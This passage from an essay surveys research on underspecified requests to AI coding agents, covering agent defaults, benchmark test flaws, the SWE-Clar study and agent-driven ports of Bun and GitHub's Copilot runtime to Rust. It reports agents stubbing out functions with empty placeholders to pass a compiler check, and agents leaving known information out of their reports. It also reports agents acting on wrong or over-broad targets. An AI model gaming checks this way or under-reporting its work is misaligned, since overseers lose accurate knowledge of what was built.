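An experiment in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) suggests which details are worth writing down. In it, 72 people who had taken requirements engineering courses used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to build one of two small Python programs. One program suggested meeting times, and the other checked whether a set of requests could share limited resources. A third of the participants prompted the model freely. Another third first filled in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a template that also covered edge cases, forbidden behaviour, tie-breaking rules and conditions that must always hold.

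Compared with free prompting, the shorter template reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%. A statement of the goal and inputs mostly repeats a model's defaults, whereas a rule for breaking ties usually does not. But the researchers wrote the hidden tests partly from rules they considered plausible, and sorted them into categories much like the longer template's headings, which probably favoured the people who used it. Nobody told those participants the hidden rules, so the template must have worked partly by making them think of cases they would otherwise have missed.

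Agreement among agents is a poor guide to which details a specification can safely omit. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes six agents that built a rate limiter from the same vague description. A rate limiter gives each client a balance of tokens that refills over time, and each request uses some of them. When a request needed 10 tokens but the balance could never exceed 5, five of the six programs told the client to retry after a finite wait. The intended answer was to tell the client never to retry, because the request could not succeed. All six programs also accepted a request needing no tokens, which they should have rejected.

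These defaults were consistent and wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. Monperrus recommends giving a specification to two independent models and treating any difference between their programs as an ambiguity. This would find many of the shop owner's ten unusual decisions, but it would miss any where both models make the same bad assumption.

### A to-do app and a firm's own rules

Conventional software therefore takes much less effort to specify than unusual software, even when the two programs are equally long. The table shows the earlier calculation for three programs with 40 decisions each.

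| Program | Bits needed | Wrong decisions on average if nothing is stated | Chance that all 40 are right if nothing is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 conventional decisions | 11.5 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 30 conventional, 10 coin tosses | 18.6 | 6.5 | 0.0002 |
| 40 coin tosses | 40 | 20 | About 1 in a trillion |

A to-do app is close to the top row. *The Specification Is the Work*, an essay on which kinds of software AI can build, calls its specification "free" because everybody already knows what such an app does. Its users also tend not to care about many details, which further reduces the work of specifying it. A successful to-do app is therefore weak evidence about requests that depend on facts the agent has never seen.

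The essay contrasts this with the systems that large companies use to manage their accounts, orders and stock. Much of what such a system must do exists only as habit, and departments may follow inconsistent rules or disagree about which rule is right. Suppose the sales department counts an order when the customer signs and the finance department counts it on delivery. An agent asked for last month's orders has no correct default, because the firm hasn't decided which rule to use. The answer is only one bit of information, but the departments may need weeks of meetings to agree on it. The calculation measures how much the agent has to be told and leaves out the work of finding out what to tell it.

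Some unwritten rules are uncontested. At OpenAI, people marked a task as in progress so that the product manager would know, moved it to review when it was ready, and attached a video of the result. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say nobody had documented these steps. Once the team wrote them in a short file, agents could follow them. The steps are ordinary, but an outsider could not have guessed which ones this team used.

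A firm does not have to restate all its rules for every change. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* recommends writing down only the "delta", the difference between what the software does now and what it should do next. Most of the remaining decisions then carry over from the existing code, including any that were wrong.

### Naur's theory in the programmers' heads

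The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that any document could contain everything programmers know about their program. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that the main product of programming is a theory held by the people who built the program. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, to mean the ability to do something well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

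His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the annotated code, extensive design documents and personal advice. In several major proposals, it still overlooked facilities built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure ineffective.

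Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". Changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thinks such resemblances, like those between faces, cannot be reduced to rules. If he is right, no specification is complete enough to replace the people who know the program.

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively. Naur's own example gives this some support, because the documents did describe the facilities that group B overlooked. A coding agent can reread the documents before every change. Language models also recognise many resemblances that nobody has stated as rules, which weakens the inference that only people can recognise them because there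 are no rules to follow.

An agent can recover other knowledge by running code. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent that had to work with the messaging service Telegram. The agent ran a short program to create a channel, looked at the reply, and wrote code to extract the new channel's identifier from replies of that form. It had learned a fact about the environment that the user had not supplied, and the code would apply that fact every time it ran.

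Experiments of this kind can show what a system does, but often not why people wanted it that way. Suppose a payroll program pays two day-shift workers a night-shift supplement because of an old legal settlement. An agent could discover these payments by running the program, but unless somebody has recorded the settlement, the agent could not work out whether a third worker should get the supplement too.

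## How ambiguous requests lead to unwanted choices

An agent with no information about the legal settlement can still finish the payroll program by picking some rule for the third worker, and the program will run whether or not that rule is right. The kind of flaw in the request partly determines how easily someone could catch a wrong choice.

### Four defects in a request

An *ambiguous* request has two or more readings. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from a programming contest. A program receives a list of numbers and has to report whether it can erase them all. It may erase the number in position *i* only if *i* + 1 does not divide that number evenly. With the list [1, 3], the program can erase the 1, because 2 does not divide it. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the program checks it against 2 and can erase it too, so the answer is yes. If the 3 stays in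 position 2, the program checks it against 3 and can't erase it, so the answer is no. The task description doesn't specify which rule applies. The answer for both of its sample lists, [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7], is yes under either rule, so a program with the wrong rule passes both samples.

A *vague* request uses a word with no sharp boundary. For example, "Delete stale branches" asks an agent to remove old lines of work from a project. A branch nobody has touched for two years is stale and one changed yesterday is not, but no particular day separates the two. Someone who makes an ambiguous request usually has one reading in mind, while someone who makes a vague request may never have thought about a cut-off.

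*Omission* means that the request leaves a point unspecified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a bug report for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The report states that a date field should not crash when someone submits an enormous year, but not what the field should return instead. The official test accepts only the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

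The last defect is a *mistaken belief*, where the user states something false about the system. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose description says that a function receives one element of a web page, although the test passes it the whole document. The request is specific on this point but wrong, so an agent that follows it exactly may fail.

### How an open point becomes a choice

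When a request leaves a detail open, the agent chooses what is most common in its training and in the material it is working with. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, separated these two influences. They asked four agents, two running Anthropic models and two running OpenAI's, to add a function to a small task-management web service. Each experiment left one of six details open, such as whether to return a task's ID as the number 1 or the text "1". The hidden tests accepted either choice.

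With no similar code to copy, the agents took the most direct option in 359 of 360 runs, for example returning the number as the database stored it. When all the existing functions did the opposite, the agents followed them, again in 359 of 360 runs. The instructions were to follow the project's conventions, which encourages copying, but they did not specify which code counted as the convention.

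In practice, the agents followed the closest code. Three files that also dealt with tasks changed the agents' choice in 96% of runs, while three files that dealt with projects, a neighbouring kind of record, changed it in only 4%. For one model, moving two examples to different files raised adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. A company may therefore follow a rule nearly everywhere and still get code that breaks it if the nearest file is an exception.

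Agents also have default tools. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that the libraries agents import follow the norms of each programming language. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, by a firm that sells this kind of research to tool vendors, examines how Claude Fable 5 handles requests that name no tool, such as "add caching". The model picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in all 55 cases and Stripe for payments in all 21. Across 20 categories, 21.4% of its picks were code it wrote itself, compared with 11% for an older model, Sonnet 4.5. In one project, the user had not asked to avoid opening an account, but the model built its own login system because the ready-made service, Supabase, required an account and keys that only the user could create.

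The agent then often delivers the result without marking what it chose. In the code, a value the user requested looks the same as one the agent supplied, and agents' written reports only partly make up for this. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked readers 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record answered 92.7% correctly, but those with only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly. The agents could answer 93.6% correctly when asked, so their reports left out information they had. The questions covered failed attempts and unresolved risks as well as choices, so this is indirect evidence about defaults. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) reports that there has been little study of whether agents disclose their choice of libraries.

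Agents do flag some choices. When Fable wrote its own cache, it left a note naming Redis, a standard caching tool, as the later replacement in all 16 cases. But across all its custom code, Fable named an alternative product in only about a third of the builds.

Finally, the agent builds later work on the choice. Once it has written one function that returns task numbers as text, that function is the nearest example for the next one. Zhu and colleagues did not test agents on their own earlier output, but an agent cannot tell from a file whether a person or a model wrote it. A detail that nobody decided on can therefore become the project's convention after three or four files, and by then other programs may depend on it. Debugging may not expose the detail. In the number-erasing task, an agent could keep improving a program that uses the wrong rule and pass the samples every time.

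### The decisions inside "delete inactive accounts"

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to "delete inactive accounts" and adds that the last-login column shows which accounts are inactive. Her request leaves at least eight decisions open, and she is wrong about the column.

| Decision | Defect | Plausible default | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as activity? | Ambiguity | Logging in | Customers who order by phone lose their accounts |
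| How long is inactive? | Vagueness | 90 days | People who shop every Christmas disappear each spring |
| Does "delete" mean erase or disable? | Ambiguity | Erase | She cannot restore an account deleted by mistake |
| Are staff and system accounts included? | Omission | Yes | The account that sends invoices overnight vanishes |
| What happens to past orders? | Omission | Delete them with the account | She loses sales records that she needs for tax |
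| What about unspent gift cards? | Omission | Ignore them | Customers lose money they have already paid |
| Should customers get a warning? | Omission | No | Nobody has a chance to object |
| Once, or every month? | Ambiguity | Every month | Deletions continue after she has forgotten the request |
| Does the column show who is inactive? | Mistaken belief | Trust her | It only began recording in March, so customers who last visited in February look as if they never came |

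None of these defaults would cause an error message, and most are reasonable in some situations. For example, if a customer has asked the shop to remove their personal data, erasing the account is correct, rather than disabling it.

The decisions also affect one another. The owner can reverse a bad cut-off in a few minutes if the agent disables accounts and keeps their orders, but the same cut-off destroys years of records if the agent erases both. Making the deletion reversible therefore reduces the damage from getting several other decisions wrong.

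### Operations on the wrong target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle requests like this one. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, clearing caches and restarting services. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

Every family has 32 versions of the same request, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four about the target, and two levels of possible damage. When the target is clearest, the prompt names it in full, and at vaguer levels it uses a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

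A program then compares the system before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and an over-broad action if the agent did more than the task required. An agent can make both errors in the same run. The table gives percentages of all runs for the five configurations, each a model inside a coding tool.

| Configuration | Correct action and nothing else | Wrong target | Over-broad | Either fault | Asked the user |
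|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

Ji and colleagues emphasise the share of faulty runs among those where the agent acted, which is higher, at 55.8% to 67.8%. DeepSeek-v4 has both the most correct runs and the most faulty ones because it acted in 83% of its runs, while the Haiku configurations acted in just under half of theirs.

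Unclear targets reduced correct runs the most, from 67.9% when the request fully named the target to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents picked a plausible object from their surroundings and went ahead. Unclear wording about the action had a smaller effect, reducing correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. If only one object fits the description, an agent can often work out what to do with it.

These rates probably overstate the danger for someone using a leading agent today. Two of the three models are small, cheap ones, and the researchers turned off requests for permission before each command. An unclear target also doesn't explain every fault, since agents still made mistakes in about a third of the runs where they acted on a fully named target. But three quarters of the prompts that fully named the target were less than fully clear about the action. The steep decline as the target becomes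 less clear is better evidence than any single rate, because only the wording changed.

### What happens when the user writes more rules

The shop owner could avoid these problems by writing down all her decisions, but each rule she adds is another the agent can miss. A longer request can therefore narrow the specification gap while widening the implementation gap.

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 software projects. Each project has about seven rounds of instructions and about 91 rules on matters such as naming, file placement and testing. The best model, GLM-5.2, broke about 20% of the rules, and most models followed every rule in fewer than 10% of rounds.

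The second result partly reflects the number of rules in each round. With 13 rules in a round, an agent that had an independent 80% chance of following each one would complete only 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, of rounds without a violation, even if the rules didn't interfere with one another. But compliance also fell quickly as sessions grew longer, which this arithmetic cannot explain.

Experiments that directly vary the number of instructions do find that models follow each one less reliably as the number grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews one in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, even the best model included only 68%. In another, five models were given between 10 and 160 rules, and almost every answer broke at least one rule by the time there were 80. *Intent Coding* (Fang, Dong et al., 2026) reports a much steeper drop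 in code written by DeepSeek-Coder, a small and by now old model, from 93% correct with two constraints to 23% with four. If the model had missed each constraint independently and at the same rate, about 86% would have been correct with four, although those tasks also included kinds of constraint that some of the easier tasks lacked.

The length of the instructions seems to matter less than how much the agent has to do at once. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed one simple instruction in files of 25 to 500 lines and detected no difference in compliance. However, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote, though not steadily. Zhu and colleagues found that a single written rule stating that it took priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, while a code example without the rule succeeded in 38.

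According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents may break stated rules because they overlook them or prioritize common patterns in the surrounding code. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement but later commits to one that doesn't. In its example, an agent extending a Python library aimed to keep a particular error, although the task hadn't asked it to. The agent failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

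Writing more can still be worthwhile. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, the longer template reduced failures on hidden tests by nearly half. The shop owner's nine decisions are also far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of rules in these tests.

### Tests that demand unstated details

Coding benchmarks accidentally measure how often written tasks are incomplete. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 issues, which are bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Agents don't see the tests, which come from the change that originally resolved each issue. If an issue omits something the tests check, an agent can solve the problem as described and still fail.

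OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

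OpenAI had selected tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to judge all 500 tasks and flagged 23% for tests stricter than the task text. They also flagged 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken in some way. Dan and colleagues repaired the same set and found 141 tasks whose tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never stated. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 prompts in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, as underspecified.

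Aggarwal and Hu then checked whether the strict tests had rejected good programs. They had a language model loosen only the requirements that the text left open, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best entries, and 61% passed. Looser tests also let some bad programs through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit, but it suggests that many apparent coding failures were failures to guess an unstated detail.

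Some successes were not good evidence of skill either. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. One task required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. It could fill this gap because the answer was public, but it would have no such memory of the shop owner's gift-card policy.

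### Which open choices matter

Most of these details may make no difference to anyone, and the audits partly support this. Among the 138 hard tasks, tests that required one way of writing the solution were almost twice as common as tests for missing functionality, and no user would care whether a function is called `get_annotation`. Default choices are also often right. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine, each because its tests required one specific choice, but nearly all the top agents passed them.

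So the number of open choices says little about how much harm they do. A better measure is the expected cost of leaving a choice to the agent,

expected cost = (1 − *p*) × *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the default matches what the user wants and *c* is the cost of a mismatch, including any damage before someone notices. Suppose an agent has an even chance of picking the right colour for a button, and a wrong colour takes two minutes to change. The expected cost is one minute. If the agent is 98% likely to be right about keeping past orders, but rebuilding lost records would take 200 hours, the expected cost is four hours. The safer-looking default is 240 times as expensive.

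A user can judge whether a choice matters by asking whether she would accept every program that a competent developer might write after reading only her request. She would accept any function name, but not every definition of "inactive". This question is adapted from Aggarwal and Hu, who asked their judges whether every competent developer who had read only the task would write a fix that passed the tests.

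A default is more likely to be right when the agent can find the answer in the code. OpenAI's reviewers distinguished ordinary ambiguity, which an agent can often resolve by studying nearby code, from details that nobody could reasonably infer. The code usually shows the format of a task number, but it may not show the shop's obligations to customers with gift cards. An agent that finds no answer will use whatever is common elsewhere.

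The harm from a mismatch depends on how much the action affects and whether anyone can undo it. Ji and colleagues found over-broad actions in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs across the seven areas where the agent had to change one contained object, such as a branch or a build file. The rates were 59.8% and 77.2% in the two areas where it worked through shared controls, such as traffic routing or alert settings. A mistake in a shared control also affects systems that weren't part of the request.

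A trial run can reveal some of these differences with little effort. The owner could have the agent list the accounts it would delete under a 90-day limit and under a two-year limit, without deleting any. The cut-off hardly matters if the lists are nearly the same, but if the 90-day list has 4,000 more names, the choice deserves her attention. She may also recognise some of the customers on it.

Nobody could review every choice this way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which studied agents that use web browsers, points out that many assumptions arise mid-task, where no one could have predicted them. Asking about all of them would overburden the user. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that turns each decision into an explicit, testable choice. People who tried it wanted it for critical tasks or when they were unsure what they wanted,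 but many preferred an ordinary agent for small edits with a clear goal.

The agents that Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the prompt described a contained, low-impact setting, and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live system where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. This suggests that their defaults were not limited to low-stakes choices.

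## How well agents build when the requirements are complete

Agents act on the wrong target more often when a request is vague, but a clearer request doesn't help if the agent would still write faulty code from it. Testing whether specification or code generation is the binding constraint therefore requires varying the request and the agent separately.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a large part of this test in *SWE-Clar*. They turned 100 jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, into programming tasks. Each client had paid at least $4,000, and each job had at least eight milestones and 20 messages between client and freelancer. They used GPT-6 Astra to extract 512 requirements from these messages, about five per task, and two reviewers with industry experience checked them.

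### How SWE-Clar separates understanding from coding

The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and a starter project that meets none of the 512 requirements. The standard protocol then has four steps:

1. The agent inspects the files and questions a simulated client, which is a language model with the complete requirements. There is no limit on questions, but the client answers only what the agent asks and does not supply the whole list on request. A supervisor model checks every reply.
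2. When the agent ends the conversation, the researchers freeze everything it has learned so far and start two separate runs from that point.
3. In one run, the agent writes the software without further help. It passes the task only if the software passes every hidden test.
4. In the other run, the agent answers questions about what the software should do. A judge model gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

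Suppose a client wants a booking program that refunds some cancellations. The agent might be asked which cancellations qualify, while a test would submit cancellations that qualify and ones that don't to the finished program. The agent answers questions and builds the program in separate runs because a question could alert it to a rule it had missed.

### The same agent with more information

Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, also attempted all 100 tasks with the complete requirements from the start and no client contact.

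| What the agent received | Luna: tasks passed | Luna: requirements met | Flash: tasks passed | Flash: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request and files only | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| The same, plus answers to its questions | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Missing requirements were the largest cause of failure for both models. Complete requirements raised Luna's score by 69 points compared with no contact, and asking questions recovered 43 of those points. Flash recovered 34 of 66 points by asking questions. Even with complete requirements, Luna failed 25 tasks and Flash failed 29.

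The first section's formula, in which the share of useful programs is *s* × *b*, allows a rough comparison of the two inputs. Luna scored 0.75 with complete requirements, so we can take that as *b*, the chance that it builds what it has been told to build. It scored 0.49 after asking questions, so *s*, the chance that it had every requirement it needed, was about 0.49 / 0.75 = 0.65.

| | *s* after asking | *b* | Gain from perfect requirements | Gain from perfect coding |
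|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.65 | 0.75 | 26 points | 16 points |
| Flash | 0.55 | 0.71 | 32 points | 16 points |

Requirements and coding ability both limit these models, but requirements limit them more. With no client contact, *s* falls to about 0.08 for Luna, so even flawless coding would have raised its score only from 6% to 8%. These estimates assume that the two kinds of failure are independent and that a better coder would be no better at guessing missing requirements. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic.

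The scoring also magnifies the effect of small omissions, because a single unmet requirement fails the whole task. Without client contact, Luna met more than a third of the individual requirements but passed only 6% of the tasks. The pass rates therefore overstate the loss to a client who could send the program back for a correction.

More contact with the client sometimes made results worse. When the agents could keep asking questions while writing code, Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also explained the requirements less accurately afterwards. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. For these two models at least, being able to ask someone who knows the requirements is therefore not the same as having a complete specification.

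### A better model with the same information

All nine models in the study followed the standard protocol. The third and fourth columns below combine the two runs. The third gives the share of the 512 requirements that each model explained correctly, and the fourth gives how often its code passed the tests for the ones it explained correctly.

| Model | Tasks passed | Requirements explained correctly | Share of those that it built correctly | Cost per task |
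|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 79% | 90% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 76% | 91% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 76% | 91% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 62% | 90% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 74% | 91% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 64% | 90% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 63% | 88% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 50% | 88% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 57% | 86% | $0.10 |

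Giving Luna the complete requirements raised the pass rate by 26 points, while replacing it with GPT-6 Astra raised the rate by 18. For Flash, the gains were 32 points from complete requirements and 28 from switching to Astra. Complete requirements helped more in both cases, but the differences are small for a sample of 100 tasks. The 95% interval for Luna's 26-point gain is 14 to 37 points.

Part of the gain from a better model comes from better specification. After its conversation with the client, GPT-6 Astra explained 79% of the requirements correctly, while Luna explained only 50%. The models differ much less in how reliably they build what they can explain, with rates from 86% to 91%. A stronger model therefore helps with both specification and code generation, and SWE-Clar has no condition in which stronger and weaker models receive the same answers.

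Switching to a better model improves results more per dollar than completing the requirements. GPT-6 Astra costs $5.29 more per task than Luna and scores 18 points higher. Complete requirements would match that gain per dollar only if they cost about $7.60, which pays for nine minutes of a client's time at $50 an hour. Few clients could write down every rule, exception and data format for a $4,000 job that quickly. Switching models is therefore the better first step for anyone using Luna, but it isn't an option for a client who already uses the best available model.

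### Requirements that agents understood and still got wrong

The two runs show which failures were coding failures. GPT-6 Astra's software failed the tests for about 11% of the requirements, and the model had correctly explained roughly two thirds of those. Luna's software failed the tests for about 18%, and the model had correctly explained only a third of those. As models get better at finding out what the client wants, a larger share of their remaining failures are coding failures.

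In one of Luna's failures, the program had to raise an error if a customer's history was malformed and return an empty result if it was valid but empty. Luna's explanation of this rule was correct, but its code began by converting its input into a list. An empty record of the wrong type therefore became a valid empty list, and the program returned an empty result instead of an error.

The answers are an imperfect measure of understanding. In another task, Luna described how a filter should work but did not mention what should happen when nothing matched, yet its code handled that case as the client wanted. Across the nine models, code passed the tests for 73% to 88% of the requirements that a model had explained only partly, so agents often filled in the rest while coding.

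Once the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the agents explained it wrongly only 3% to 6% of the time. More often, misunderstandings arose because the agents stopped asking questions too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the opening request, depending on the model.

### How far the scores apply to real clients

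The 5% and 6% scores exaggerate how badly agents guess what clients want. As in some SWE-bench tasks, the hidden tests require specific details that nobody could guess and many clients would not care about, such as how to start the software and what to call each input. The complete requirements include these details, which accounts for some of the gain when agents receive the requirements. Li and colleagues do not separate failures caused by such details from those caused by missing business rules.

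The simulated client biases the results the other way. It knew every answer and never changed its mind, and the supervisor sent back 561 of its 4,418 replies, 46% of which went from wrong to right. Real clients took longer to say what they wanted. In the original conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the opening request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. The researchers also left out design work because tests cannot judge it objectively. Clients are especially likely to discover what they want from a design by looking at it.

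The largest uncertainty is how much complete requirements would help the leading models, since only Luna and Flash ran in all three conditions. GPT-6 Astra passes 67% of the tasks after asking its own questions, so complete requirements could add at most 33 percentage points, and less if it still made coding mistakes. Astra also helped write the tasks, tests and reference programs, which may have favoured it. Agents also score lower on TiGanEval, another benchmark, when they receive partial rather than full instructions, so the effect of missing requirements is not unique to SWE-Clar.

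### Porting Bun with the old program as the specification

Some software projects begin with nearly complete requirements. When engineers port a program (rewrite it in another programming language), the old version already defines most of what the new one should do. If coding agents are good at implementation, ports should go unusually well.

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes porting its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran in parallel, and the model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port.

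Bun's tests were unusually well suited to the job. They are written in TypeScript and check Bun's behavior from the outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system they make almost 1.4 million checks. The agents could run the tests, read the errors and try again. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port into the main version of the project once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

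This feedback is a major difference from SWE-Clar, where even an agent with complete requirements never sees the tests. Part of the 25% to 29% failure rate there may arise because agents have only written requirements and nothing to run the program against. Sumner's budget was also far larger than the ten cents Luna spent on a task.

### What Sumner still had to decide

The old program defined what Bun should do, but not how to port it to Rust. Sumner first had to decide whether the port was worth doing. Many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes that Rust's compiler catches or its automatic clean-up prevents. His alternative was to stay with Zig and enforce stricter coding rules.

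He then chose to port everything at once, because a gradual port would have required temporary code to connect the two languages. He also decided to translate the code almost line by line, so that his team would recognise it, and leave a more natural Rust style for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Another document recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory, which Zig programmers manage by hand. Before starting on all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three.

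Even though the agents had a million checks to meet, one of Sumner's instructions was underspecified. He asked them to get every part of the program through the Rust compiler without errors, and some agents did this by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. In response, Sumner told the agents that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

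### What a million checks left out

Although every test passed, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which Sumner's team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig runs the code inside an `assert` check in every version of a program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops that code from the version that users receive. One such check also added a file to the list that Bun's development server uses for live updates, so live updates broke in some projects, although they still worked in the developers' test version.

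An agent caused another regression by writing a placeholder size of 64, with a note to replace it later, where the original program had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

These are implementation gaps when measured against the old program. They would have been specification gaps if the tests had been the only specification, because no test covered the behaviour that changed. Bun's team could recognise them as errors only because it still had the old version to compare against.

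The old behaviour was not always worth keeping, either. According to its title, one test was meant to check that Bun reported an error instead of crashing, in this case when given a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. A perfectly faithful port would have preserved those behaviours, so somebody had to judge that they were bugs.

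Merging the code did not finish the project. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found no numbered release of the Rust version by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. The project's bot had 2,475 proposed changes open at that point, so reviewing code may have become slower than writing it. But Anthropic had already been shipping the port inside Claude Code for over a month.

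### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the program that manages sessions, tools and model calls for its AI coding assistant. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that GitHub moved the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Agents wrote most of the code, and the model usage cost roughly $120,000. GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer, Stephen Toub, and a team of agents, but Jovanović points out that colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to GitHub's software development kit.

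The team replaced the runtime piece by piece while continuing to release new versions. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) and relied on an interface that lets JavaScript programs call code in other languages. People therefore had to decide where to divide the program and how the old and new parts would work together until the port was complete.

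They also had to choose the language, and decided against Microsoft's .NET. They had to decide how other programs should run the finished runtime as well. In GitHub's benchmarks, it was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster inside the program that uses it. As of October 2026, running it inside the program was still optional. GitHub could not answer any of these questions from the old TypeScript code, which described what the runtime did and not what GitHub wanted from a new one.

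### When code was the limit

Smaller ports followed the same approach. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to port the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in two weeks. The old and new versions had to give identical output, byte for byte. The old program is a more complete specification than any list of tests because developers can compare the two versions on any input. The developer still chose what to port, in what order, and what the code should look like, using hundreds of short prompts.

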